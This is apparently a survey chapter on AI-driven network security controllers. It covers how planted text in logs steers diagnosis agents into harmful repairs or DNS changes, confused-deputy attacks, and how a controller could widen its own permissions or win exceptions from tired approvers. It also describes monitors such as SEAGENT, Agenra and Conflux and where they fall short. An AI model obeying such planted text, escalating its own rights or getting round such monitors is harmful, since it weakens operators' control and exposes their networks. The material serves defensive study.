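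King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much the order of the machines matters. When they shuffled the list in CAGE 2, a model that depended on positions scored −1,951, barely better than random actions, which score about −1,999. They also built models that represent the network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines. These models use the same calculation to describe every machine from its own features and its neighbours', so they don't depend on the list's order. Shuffling changed their scores by less than 2%.

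New network layouts are a harder test than a shuffled list. King and colleagues trained agents on one random network in Yawning Titan and tested them, without retraining, on 50 others of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker never compromised a machine.

| Agent | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a list | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Best graph model | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.996 |

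The researchers suggest that larger training networks gave the graph model more varied experience, although this doesn't explain why it did worse with 20 machines than with 10. The score counts only compromised machines, so an agent with a near-perfect score could still have been disruptive. In CAGE 2, adding eight user machines caused trouble even for the graph models, and a growing company might add that many in a month.

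A change in the attacker's pace alone can make a policy perform worse. Cardiff, one of the two best entries in the original CAGE 2 contest, has a separate policy for each of two known attackers and chooses between them by trying to identify the attacker. King and colleagues made the attackers do nothing about half the time. Cardiff then picked the wrong policy against one of them, and its score worsened by as much as 1,982%.

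*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes an agent that chooses among five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". Ordinary code then finds the machine that fits. A single agent, copied into all five defended segments of the CAGE 4 network, scored an average of −2,048 per episode, compared with −2,825 for conventional agents and −6,650 with no defence. It acted in 6% to 7% of steps, while the conventional agents acted in about a third.

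The agent had trained on the same five segments, with only the number of active machines varying, so these scores don't measure performance on unseen networks. They do show that one policy can handle several layouts. The agent can't block or allow traffic between zones, so the result provides little evidence about firewall changes.

### Changes that are safe alone and unsafe together

A controller may predict its own change correctly and still break an invariant, because somebody else is changing the settings at the same time. Suppose the example firewall has two overlapping rules for the web server, and no others that let customers in:

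1. Allow anyone to reach the web server on port 443.
2. Allow anyone to reach the web server on ports 80 to 443.

The controller detects that rule 2 already covers port 443 and proposes to delete rule 1. Meanwhile, an administrator wants to close the ports that customers don't need and proposes to delete rule 2, since rule 1 keeps port 443 open. Each checks invariant B against the current list, and both checks correctly pass. After both deletions, no rule matches a customer's connection, so the firewall refuses it.

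A reviewer could not find a mistake by looking at either edit alone. Reviewing ten pending edits separately takes only ten checks, but the edits can go live in 1,023 different combinations. Checking each edit against the current list just before applying it would catch this case, if nobody else can alter the list between the check and the change.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an accident of this type in October 2025, without any learned controller. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the root cause was a race condition, a bug in which the outcome depends on the timing of two processes. These processes updated the internet address records for DynamoDB, an AWS database service. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, one process was running slowly and applied an old plan after its check had gone out of date. The other then deleted that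 plan during a routine clean-up, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

Programs that needed DynamoDB could no longer find it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the disruption lasted from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 pm the next day, as faults spread to other services.

### Comparison with human mistakes

Human administrators make all of these mistakes too. Cloudflare's engineers mispredicted the effect of a database permission change in November 2025, and the DynamoDB outage did not involve a learned controller. Before a company rejects a controller because it sometimes breaks things, it should check how often its own staff do the same.

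A controller can have a lower error rate than an administrator and still cause more errors, because it makes many more changes. Suppose an administrator makes ten changes a week and gets 1% of them wrong, while a controller makes 200 a day and gets 0.1% wrong. The controller's error rate is a tenth of the administrator's, but on average it causes an error every five days, while the administrator causes one every ten weeks.

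A controller may also repeat its errors. If its block on the shared proxy expires after an hour, the customers return with the same traffic pattern and the controller blocks them again. An administrator would probably stop after the first complaint, but complaints don't reach the controller.

Mistakes at different sites are also more likely to coincide when the sites run the same controller. Suppose each of 100 companies has a 1% chance each week of an error that causes an outage. If their administrators err independently, an average of one company has an outage each week, and all 100 almost never fail together. If they all run the same controller and an unusual input triggers the same error everywhere, there is a 1% chance each week that all 100 fail at once. The average number of outages is the same, but there may not be enough technicians to repair 100 networks on the same day.

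Uniformity also has advantages. Once engineers understand an error in a shared controller, they can correct it at every site, whereas 100 administrators may each have to learn to avoid it separately. A controller can also undo a bad change within seconds if it receives a signal that the change was bad. Whether these advantages outweigh the risks depends partly on how often controllers and administrators each break an invariant per change on the same network. The simulator studies above compared agents with other agents, random actions or no defence, but not with human administrators.

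## How attackers steer a controller through the data it reads

An outsider can influence a controller without access to any of its settings, because outsiders write part of what it reads. When someone asks the example company's web server for a page that doesn't exist, the server logs the failed request. The log entry includes the requested address and the browser name sent with the request, and the visitor can put almost any text in either. A controller that later investigates the errors reads this text as evidence of what went wrong.

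Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read. Usually the attacker has to find a way to get the model to read a particular document or web page. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that when the model reads logs, the defender's own system delivers the attacker's text to it, because the system records hostile requests by design.

Planted text can make a controller overlook an attack as well as make a bad change. Pandey and Bhujang planted text in logs of attacks and had GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, assess them. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack harmless, but text that falsely claimed a security administrator's authority made it mislabel 68% of attacks when it had no defences. When the model had to write summaries, text that imitated the log's formatting made it omit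 or play down the attack 96% of the time. The best of three simple defences cut the planted text's average success rate across all tests from 26.6% to 11.8%.

### A false diagnosis in the error log

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of agents that also choose repairs. The agents in the study diagnose and fix faults in cloud software, which is part of AIOps (AI for IT operations). They aren't dedicated security controllers, but they read the same kinds of telemetry and can run commands that change settings.

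The attacker in the study has no account with special privileges and can only use the public website. They don't know which language model the agent uses, which requests the system logs, or whether a person approves the agent's repairs.

The attacker first scans the website to find out what software it runs. An automated tool then sends malformed requests, with the attacker's text in every field it can safely alter. The requests are malformed because systems usually log failed requests in detail. On one application, 120 requests left 29 records containing the attacker's text. The errors also trigger an alert, which in the tests took more than 100 failures in a minute, and the alert starts the agent. The agent then collects the logs, which contain the attacker's text.

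The attacker's text gives a plausible but false explanation of the errors and a repair that would make sense if the explanation were true. The agent's task is to find a cause and a repair, and the text supplies both instead of telling the agent to abandon its task. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, after the tendency of trained systems to take shortcuts to a reward.

They tested it on three applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site), two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted one of three harmful repairs:

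- adding an untrusted source of software
- returning a program to an old version with known flaws
- weakening the configuration, for example by switching health checks from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one

This gave 36 combinations, each run five times, for 180 trials. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average, and in 88% of those that aimed to weaken the configuration.

A trial counted as a success if the agent's final answer matched the attacker's repair, as judged by another language model. The researchers checked 20 of the verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. The 90% is therefore the rate at which agents chose the harmful repair, and a person reviewing the answer might still have rejected it. But the agents made the repair harder to reject by adding true details that the attacker had never supplied, such as the exact version of the web server.

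For comparison, the researchers tried ten standard prompt injections, three times each, on the setup that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others. The successful attack seems to have worked because it fitted the agent's task, not because the agent obeyed an order in a log.

This may also be why detectors missed most of the planted text. Two prompt-injection detectors, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, flagged none of it, and a research detector, DataSentinel, caught 15%.

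The format of the telemetry made more difference. On the hotel site, the attacker's text could appear only inside web addresses, where the standard encoding of spaces and punctuation garbled it, and the attack succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 97% on the social network. The attack also worked when no alert prompted the agent. An agent using GPT-4.1 that inspected the system on a schedule chose the attacker's repair in 11 of 15 runs.

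### Whether better models resist

Better models may be less vulnerable to this attack. Pasquini and colleagues found some support for this, since the attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% of the time against the newer GPT-4.1. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, and tests on more recent ones have had mixed results.

In *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), eight models investigated faults using cloud logs, with tools for running commands. Shah planted 32 different attacks in the logs and ran each five times per model. The test system intercepted the commands, so none of them took effect. These are the results for five of the models:

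| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's command, but it ran other dangerous commands in about a fifth of the trials. It ran none on the harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on poisoned ones, so the attack clearly caused only the commands that exactly copied the attacker's.

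A model could detect an attack and still act on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one planted command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to the attacker. It then issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting if the test system had not intercepted it.

Sonnet 4.6 did much worse in a demonstration by Tenet, a security startup, in August 2026. According to SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet sent a request that Cloudflare's web firewall blocked and logged, and the log entry carried the attack to an agent asked to review the log. The agent then changed the company's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find its domain, so that an attacker could redirect its traffic. The attack worked about nine times in ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6.

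The results may differ because Shah used a fixed set of texts, while Tenet adapted its text to the target. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that Tenet had one AI agent write the attack and revise it each time another agent refused. Tenet sells protection against such attacks and ran the demonstration in a lab, so its success rate may not hold for ordinary deployments. Tenet's result is still a reason not to treat a 0% attack success rate on a fixed test as proof of immunity.

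The simulated incidents that Barnes gave to GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 also contained planted instructions. Crude instructions worked in at most 7% of cases, but those written to fit the incident worked in 15% to 25%. An instruction counted as working if the model used a detail that appeared only in the planted text, such as a machine's name.

Rates like these are too high for a controller that acts alone, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

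1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, ten attempts will succeed at least once about 89% of the time. At 1%, an attacker needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and each attempt may take only a few web requests. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that rejects a text once will probably reject it again, but the attacker can vary the text. Repeated failures may also alert the defender. Models released since these tests may well resist better, but their failure rate would have to be very low to make this attack impractical.

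Instructions prevent more of these attacks than one might expect. When Shah told the models to investigate and report but not to fix anything, seven of the eight ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, though Llama still did so in 30%. But a controller has to change settings, so it can't operate under this instruction.

Adding a second agent as a reviewer may not help either. In another of Tenet's demonstrations, an agent at Sentry, an error-tracking service, read a repair that the attacker had planted and passed it on as its own finding. A coding agent accepted the finding and ran the attacker's code.

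### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

A defender can remove bad text before the model reads it, rather than rely on the model to recognise it. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield to do this. Despite its name, it filters only the agent's input and does not filter its actions.

Before deployment, AIOpsShield tests the defender's own application with the attackers' method. It sends malformed requests with a unique marker in every field, then searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field in these records that contains the marker. A language model then drafts a template for each type of log message, separating the fixed wording from the outsider's text. For strictly structured records, ordinary code does this instead.

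When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell, for example, that forty sign-ins failed under one user name. Human operators can still read the original.

The researchers repeated their attacks on all three applications with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. To check whether the missing text made an agent worse at its normal work, they also ran 12 tasks three times each. The agent succeeded 18 times without AIOpsShield and 17 times with it. This shows no sign of a large loss, but the test is too small to rule out a modest one.

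A filter that looks for suspicious wording can miss text that an attacker plants in the logs. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on three production models succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Attacks still succeeded 76.4% of the time when the planted text was split across several log entries, which a filter examining one entry at a time would miss. Combining input filters, stricter instructions and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

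AIOpsShield depends on the defender finding every field that outsiders can write to. Defenders have an advantage because they can read their own source code, but an update that adds a log message could open a gap until someone repeats the setup. Some messages may also have too little structure for a template. AIOpsShield does not protect against an attacker who attacks another way, such as by installing a malicious tool for the agent to use.

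Replacing user text with labels did little harm in the tests, but it may do more in security work. The test tasks involved faults such as a wrong port number, which an agent can diagnose without knowing what users typed. When someone tries to break into the example company's database through a form on its website, the clearest evidence may be the text they typed, and a controller that sees only a label would miss it. A conventional detector could examine the raw text and give the controller only a verdict, but the controller would then be misled whenever the detector was wrong.

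Removing text also doesn't stop an outsider from causing a burst of failed sign-ins or requests, which the controller will still count. The allergy attacks on signature generators worked this way, without giving the generator any instructions.

### Attacks on reinforcement-learning defenders

Many reinforcement-learning policies read only numbers, such as how many failed sign-ins each machine produced, so an attacker has to change those numbers to steer the policy and can't do it by putting a persuasive sentence in a log.

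Early research let attackers change a controller's data directly. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) describes work in which attackers interfered with a defender's training, and the defender then let them compromise a much larger part of the network. In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021), Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues argued that direct changes to a defender's data were unrealistic, because cryptography can protect logs and traffic from tampering. That protection covers log entries after an uncompromised machine has written them, but an attacker who controls the machine can make it write false entries with valid signatures.

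Molina-Markham and colleagues gave their attacker control of some machines on the network but not of the equipment that manages it. The attacker biases what the defender observes by performing actions that look like normal work, such as copying files or opening remote sessions. In principle, they do this in two steps. They first look for a false observation ô that would lead the defender's policy π to actions a that serve the attacker best. This means maximising

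E[r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + γ²r̂₃ + …], with each a drawn from π(a | ô),

in which r̂ is a reward that measures the attacker's success and γ is a discount. They then work out which sequence of actions x on the compromised machines would most probably produce that observation, using the distribution p(x | ô).

The researchers left a full test of this method to later work and ran a simpler experiment. A defender could isolate any machine on a ten-machine network or move it to a decoy network. After training against an ordinary data thief, the best defender usually lured the thief into stealing fake data. When the thief mixed in normal-looking actions during training, the defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the thief got the real data most of the time.

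This warning applies mainly to controllers that learn on a network where an attacker is already active. A policy trained in a clean simulator and then frozen can't learn the wrong lesson this way, although an attacker may still find behaviour that the policy misreads. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021) concludes that defenders should be trained and tested against a range of attackers, including ones who target the defender itself.

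The later paper by Burbano and colleagues, *Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers*, assumes a stronger attacker, who has already compromised part of the defence system. Pasquini and colleagues describe this attacker as able to create or alter logs and alerts at will. The analysis is meant to find which parts of a defence would give an attacker the most control, so that defenders can protect those first. On the example network, it might show whether the company should spend more on securing the firewall's log or the guest Wi-Fi sensor.

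These assumptions matter when comparing results. Pasquini's attacker only needs to load the website, while the other two attackers must break in first. An attacker who is already inside has other options but may still benefit from steering the controller, which can change settings that the compromised machines can't.

Attackers can also beat these defenders without falsifying anything. *Trident* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter language model that learned to plan attacks against trained defenders. Among other things, it learned to avoid decoys. Its attacks worsened the defenders' performance in CAGE 4 by an average of 628% and cut their reward in another simulator, CyberWheel, by more than 99%.

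### Requiring evidence before action

Another defence is to limit what the controller can do in response to telemetry, since some of it will be misleading. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) presents C-MADF, a system designed to counter attackers who disturb telemetry to make harmless behaviour look malicious or to provoke an overreaction.

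C-MADF first learns a causal model from past telemetry, which shows which events cause which others. It turns this model into a loop-free map of permitted steps that the controller must follow. The map is meant to prevent the controller from taking disruptive actions before it has gathered the required evidence. On the example network, the controller might be allowed to isolate a staff laptop only after checking the sign-in records and the programs running on the laptop.

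Two policies then assess each step. One is designed to stop threats, and the other is designed to be cautious and challenge the first. The system combines how far they agree, how much evidence there is and how good the explanation is into a single score, which helps determine whether it acts alone or asks a person.

On CICIoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, C-MADF had a false-positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 99.7%, and it caught 96.1% of attacks.

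The precision would be far lower on an ordinary network. If these three figures use the usual definitions, the test had about six malicious items for every harmless one. In the earlier example of a million daily events, 20 of them malicious, the same error rates would produce about 19 correct alarms and 18,000 false ones a day, so about 0.1% of alarms would be correct.

Recorded traffic also doesn't change in response to the defender, so these figures don't show how C-MADF would perform against an attacker who had studied its map. Such an attacker might plant evidence for every check the map requires. In the laptop example, they would have to falsify both the sign-in records and the list of running programs. Falsifying both is harder than falsifying one if they come from separate systems, but not if the laptop reports both.

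## Controllers that can change their own permissions

A limit on a controller works only while the controller can't edit it. This applies to C-MADF's map of permitted steps, cloud permissions, and approval settings. Misleading telemetry can do more damage if the controller can widen its own permissions.

Security researchers describe who can do what with an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, meaning anything that acts (a person, an account, a program), and a column for each object that subjects act on. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Part of the matrix for the example company might look like this:

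| Subject | Firewall rules | Customer database | Permission policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | edit | none | edit |
| Administrator | edit | read, edit | edit |
| Backup account | none | read | none |

The permission policy is a file that sets what each account, including the controller's own, may read or edit. The company may have had a good reason to let the controller edit this file, such as the need to suspend a staff member's account during an attack.

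### From one right to all of them

The controller can get from this row to full access in three steps:

1. It adds a line to the policy that allows the controller to read the database.
2. The system that enforces the policy loads the new line, so "read" now appears in the controller's cell for the database.
3. The controller repeats this for every other right the policy can grant, including any right to edit further policies.

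Let G(p) be the set of rights that a policy p can grant to the controller. The rights the controller can reach are then the smallest set R that includes its present rights and satisfies

if "edit p" is in R, then every right in G(p) is in R.

A reviewer should judge the controller by R rather than by its row in the matrix, because the row lists two rights while R includes everything the permission policy can grant.

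A controller's first change to its own permissions can look like a routine fix. If a system blocks a repair because the controller lacks a permission, a controller trained to complete repairs may well try to add it.

### Whether a right can ever leak

R is easy to compute in the example because there is only one way to gain a right. Real systems have many commands that change permissions, and one command can make another possible. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a program could work out what permissions such commands could eventually produce.

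In their model, each command checks that the matrix contains certain rights, then adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that lacked it. A leak can be harmless, as when an administrator gives a colleague access. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before testing for leaks. For the controller, this means removing the administrators and checking which rights it could gain without their help.

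Harrison and colleagues proved that whether a right can leak is undecidable, which means that no program can answer the question correctly for every system. Their proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They represented the tape as a chain of subjects, each of which owns the next, and used rights to record the symbols and the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and a move past the end of the tape creates a new subject. One particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. Because no program can predict this for every Turing machine, none can predict every leak.

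There is even a single fixed set of commands for which no program can give the right answer for every starting matrix.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found errors in other parts of the original paper, but the main result stands. They also examined a version of the question that fits the controller better, whether a particular subject can ever gain a particular right over a particular object, and this is undecidable too.

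The result still allows for a proof that one company's permissions are safe. Harrison and colleagues pointed out that it only means people have to work on individual systems or restricted kinds of system.

### Systems that can be checked

One restricted kind of system allows each command only a single operation. A program can then always find the answer, and for any fixed set of commands, its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. Few real systems meet this restriction, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

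Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, because the matrix can then have only finitely many states. There may still be far too many to search. Harrison and colleagues showed that this case is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the known methods for such problems can take exponential time. Every real computer has finite storage, which also limits the matrix to finitely many states, but searching them can be impractical for the same reason.

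Take-grant systems are much easier to check. They represent permissions as a graph and let rights move in two ways. A subject with the "take" right over another can take any right the other holds, and a subject with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. If the controller can take rights from a maintenance account that can edit the permission policy, the controller can gain the right to edit it too. A program can find such routes by following the graph's connections. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in the textbook *Computer Security*, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a system, also from 1976, in which this takes time proportional to the system's size. But take-grant rules are crude. They can't let an account pass on its right to read without also letting it pass on its right to edit.

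This is a reason to keep the commands that affect a controller's permissions few and simple. A controller that can't create accounts or roles avoids the condition that made the general question undecidable. If it also can't change the policy that covers it, the three steps above can't begin. Designers still have to look for indirect routes, and a solver can search for some of them each time the policy changes.

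### Granting only what one holds

Some controllers need to grant permissions as part of their job. A common safeguard is to stop anyone from granting a right they don't hold. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, normally stops users from creating or editing a role that contains permissions they lack, unless an administrator has given them a special right to escalate. Amazon's cloud has permission boundaries, which cap what an account can do regardless of what its policies grant. An administrator can let a controller create accounts only if each one has such a boundary.

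In the example, this rule blocks the first of the three steps, because the controller doesn't have the right to read the database and so can't grant it to itself. The rule can be strict enough to lock owners out of their own files. Tripunitara and Li describe a system in which Alice owns a file that nobody may read. Only someone who already has the right to read the file can grant it, so nobody, including Alice, will ever be able to read it.

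The rule doesn't cover the removal of a prohibition. Many policies contain denials as well as permissions, and what an account can actually do is

effective rights = permissions − denials.

Suppose all the company's service accounts may read the database, and a separate line denies this to the controller. If the controller deletes that line, it gains access without granting itself anything. Deleting its own permission boundary would work the same way. A better rule would compare the controller's effective rights before and after each edit, and block any edit that adds to them.

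The controller may also act through another identity. The backup account can read the database, so if the controller can edit the script that this account runs every night, it can make the script copy the data elsewhere without any change to the controller's own row in the matrix. Kubernetes has a similar gap, since an account that is allowed to start programs in one part of a cluster can usually run them under other service accounts there.

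Language-model agents can effectively extend their own permissions by asking another agent to act for them. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) installed a web-search agent with hidden malicious instructions alongside an agent that controlled a smart lock. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it asked the lock agent to open the front door, and the lock agent did. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a program with legitimate authority uses that authority for someone who lacks it.

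The rule also limits only the rights a controller can grant, so a controller could still revoke the administrators' rights. It would gain no rights by doing so, but it would violate Invariant C, which requires that administrators can reach and stop the controller.

### Recorded failures

Coding agents provide useful evidence here because they edit files on the same machines that store their own settings. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, Anthropic's agent Claude Code failed to protect one of its own settings files if the file was missing at start-up. This could give sandboxed code the host's privileges. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. Tripunitara and Li had raised the same kind of case in theory. Programs often create a configuration file when they don't find one, so an analysis of permissions has to include files that don't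 exist yet.

The CVE Program's record *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that let an attacker run code on the user's machine, but it is too brief to show whether the agent's approval settings played any part.

The anecdote from CrowdStrike's chief executive about an agent that rewrote a security policy would be the closest match to the three steps above. But the story is second-hand, and SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike was promoting new products for securing AI agents at the same conference.

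### Monitors outside the controller

A reference monitor is a component that checks every action the controller attempts and allows or refuses it according to fixed rules. The controller must not be able to bypass or alter the monitor, which should be small enough for people to check thoroughly.

Many agents that run on a user's own computer don't meet these conditions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the code of OpenClaw, a popular agent of this type, in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. OpenClaw's permission check runs with the same privileges as the rest of the agent, so a fault in another component can defeat it. The researchers collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's code.

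A monitor also needs information that the model doesn't have. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose an agent reads a document containing a request to change the firewall. An administrator might have written it, or an attacker might have written exactly the same words. A deterministic defence that uses only the text must treat both cases alike, so it either refuses the administrator or obeys the attacker. To tell the cases apart, the defence needs a trustworthy record of who wrote the document.

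In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider established a limit on what monitors can do. Consider a monitor that watches a program's actions and can only halt it. The monitor must decide from the actions so far, without knowing what comes next. It therefore allows a complete run σ only under this condition:

σ is allowed ⇔ every finite beginning of σ passes the monitor's check.

Any requirement of this form, such as "the controller never gains a right outside a fixed list", is a safety property in the sense defined earlier. A monitor can therefore enforce it by halting the controller, provided the monitor observes and controls every relevant change. Such a monitor can't ensure that the controller eventually isolates every infected machine, because halting the controller doesn't isolate anything. Later work showed that monitors able to insert or suppress actions as well can enforce some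 requirements that aren't safety properties.

A monitor that can only halt the controller also cannot enforce requirements that compare different runs. For example, whether a guest's text caused a firewall change depends on what the controller would have done without the text, but the monitor observes only what actually happened. It can work around this by tracking where information came from and treating anything that might have influenced an action as if it had.

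### What three recent monitors check

Three systems from 2026 put such monitors around language-model agents: SEAGENT (January), Agenra (August) and Conflux (November).

SEAGENT, which Ji and colleagues built, labels each tool, agent and document store by how sensitive and trustworthy it is. While the agents handle a request, SEAGENT builds a graph of how information flows between them, the tools and the document stores. It blocks a tool call if the graph contains a forbidden path, such as one from unfiltered outside data to a tool that makes sensitive changes. SEAGENT allows any call that no policy matches, so a missing policy or a wrong label can let through a call that should be blocked.

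*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) blocks any action its policy doesn't allow. Each task has two lists of permissions, one from the user and one from the application, and every action needs a permission from both. Each permission has a quota, which is a single use by default. Failed attempts count toward the quota, so the agent can't keep retrying. The monitor can also check where a value came from, for example that an email address came from the company directory and not from a message.

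Conflux starts from the organisation's existing permissions. It records everyone whose information has influenced an action, and allows the action only if all of them have permission for it. For a set X of people and agents, the permitted actions are

Permitted(X) = {a : every u in X may do a}.

Adding someone to X can only shrink this set. If an administrator and a guest have both influenced a firewall change, Conflux refuses the change because the guest isn't allowed to make it. Conflux doesn't need to detect whether the guest's text was malicious.

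This would cause trouble for a security controller, because outsiders write part of what it reads. Once the controller has read the web server's log, Conflux would block it from changing the firewall, since the anonymous visitors who contribute to the log have no right to change it. SEAGENT would also block the change if someone had labelled the log as unfiltered outside data and the firewall tool as sensitive.

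The company could put a trusted step in between, such as an ordinary program that reads the log and passes on only the number of failed sign-ins. Agenra lets an application declare such steps, and a SEAGENT user could label the program's output as trusted. If the step dropped the visitors from the record, Conflux's guarantee would no longer apply, because the visitors still influenced the number.

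### What the proofs cover

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that, under five assumptions, no action goes ahead if anyone who influenced it lacks permission:

- every action passes through the monitor
- the record includes everyone who influenced the action
- the program really applies the rule
- the action that runs is the one the monitor checked, under permissions that are still current
- the set of influences is known and isn't empty

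The proof applies only to fixed permissions. Conflux has a design for delegation, in which one party can give another only rights it holds itself, but the running system rejects all delegation. A controller under Conflux therefore couldn't grant permissions, even if that were part of its job.

Agenra's proofs cover changes to permissions. These changes are harder to judge than they look, because widening a permission can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. Suppose a task allows an agent to delete objects A and B once each. The permission list first allows one deletion of B, then one deletion of A, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either object and the agent deletes A first, that deletion uses up the widened permission. Only the permission for A is left, so the agent can't delete B but can delete A a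 second time.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues check a change by comparing the old and new lists. They look for a relation between the two sets of usage counters under which the new counters allow every action that the old counters allow. If the relation still holds after each action, every sequence of actions that worked under the old list will also work under the new one. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies the argument.

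This certificate protects existing tasks, but it doesn't limit new permissions. Adding a second permission to delete A passes the check because everything that worked before still works. A controller that requested more permissions could pass too, so the company would need a separate check for forbidden actions. Agenra's check searches every sequence of actions, up to a chosen length, in a model of the task. In a task with six tools, searching up to six events took 0.8 seconds and searching up to eight took 154 seconds, so this works only for short tasks.

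Ji and colleagues prove less about SEAGENT. Their formal argument is about its memory, which carries information from one request to the next. They show that recalling an old entry is equivalent to receiving it again from its original source, so the memory doesn't add a new way to attack the system. This doesn't prove that the policies block every harmful action.

None of these proofs depends on the agent's model behaving well, so the guarantees of Agenra and Conflux would still hold if the controller's weights changed, as long as the monitor and its policies stayed the same.

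### What was measured

SEAGENT has the best results against attacks. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests in which tools return hostile instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAGENT. It also stopped every attack in another set of tests, InjecAgent, including those that planted instructions in stored documents. But Ji and colleagues wrote its policies with these kinds of attack in mind, and they tested the confused deputy attack only as a worked case.

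SEAGENT interfered little with normal work in most tests. It wrongly blocked none of the tasks that used one or two tools and two of those that used more (5.13%). Both involved Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as unfiltered. In a separate test with the memory switched on, accuracy fell from 72.97% to 68.29% overall and from 74.39% to 50% on tasks with two tools.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra's certificates on 51 changes to permissions. The certificates accepted all 21 changes that preserved existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers wrote these changes themselves, so the result doesn't show how often the method would work on changes that companies make. They also certified a real change, in which an open-source app builder raised its agent's message limit from five to ten.

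Their trials with live agents were less informative. Attacks caused an unprotected agent running the Qwen model to send private data in 15 of 20 attempts. Agenra reduced this to zero, but so did a simple hand-written guard. With or without a guard, the agent completed only 5 of the 20 tasks under attack. In tests with newer Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those tests couldn't show any benefit from Agenra.

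There is no comparable evidence yet for Conflux. Its runs on AgentDojo only read data, so they didn't test the monitor on attempts to change something, which is what it is for. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt did compare ways of recording influence on 351 small symbolic cases. Checking only the person who made the request let through all 48 unsafe actions. Checking everyone who might have contributed stopped all 48, but also blocked 35 of the 208 tasks that could have been done safely. Checking the actual contributors, using an accurate record, stopped all 48 and blocked none of the safe tasks. A company that adopts Conflux would therefore benefit greatly from accurate records, which may be difficult to keep.

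### What has to be trusted

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For SEAGENT, this includes the tools, the labels and the policies. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. The trusted base also includes users, because SEAGENT sometimes asks them to approve an action, and they can add a permanent exception to the policy by choosing to always allow that pattern. A controller that triggers enough of these requests might get an exception from a tired administrator, and so widen its own permissions without editing anything.

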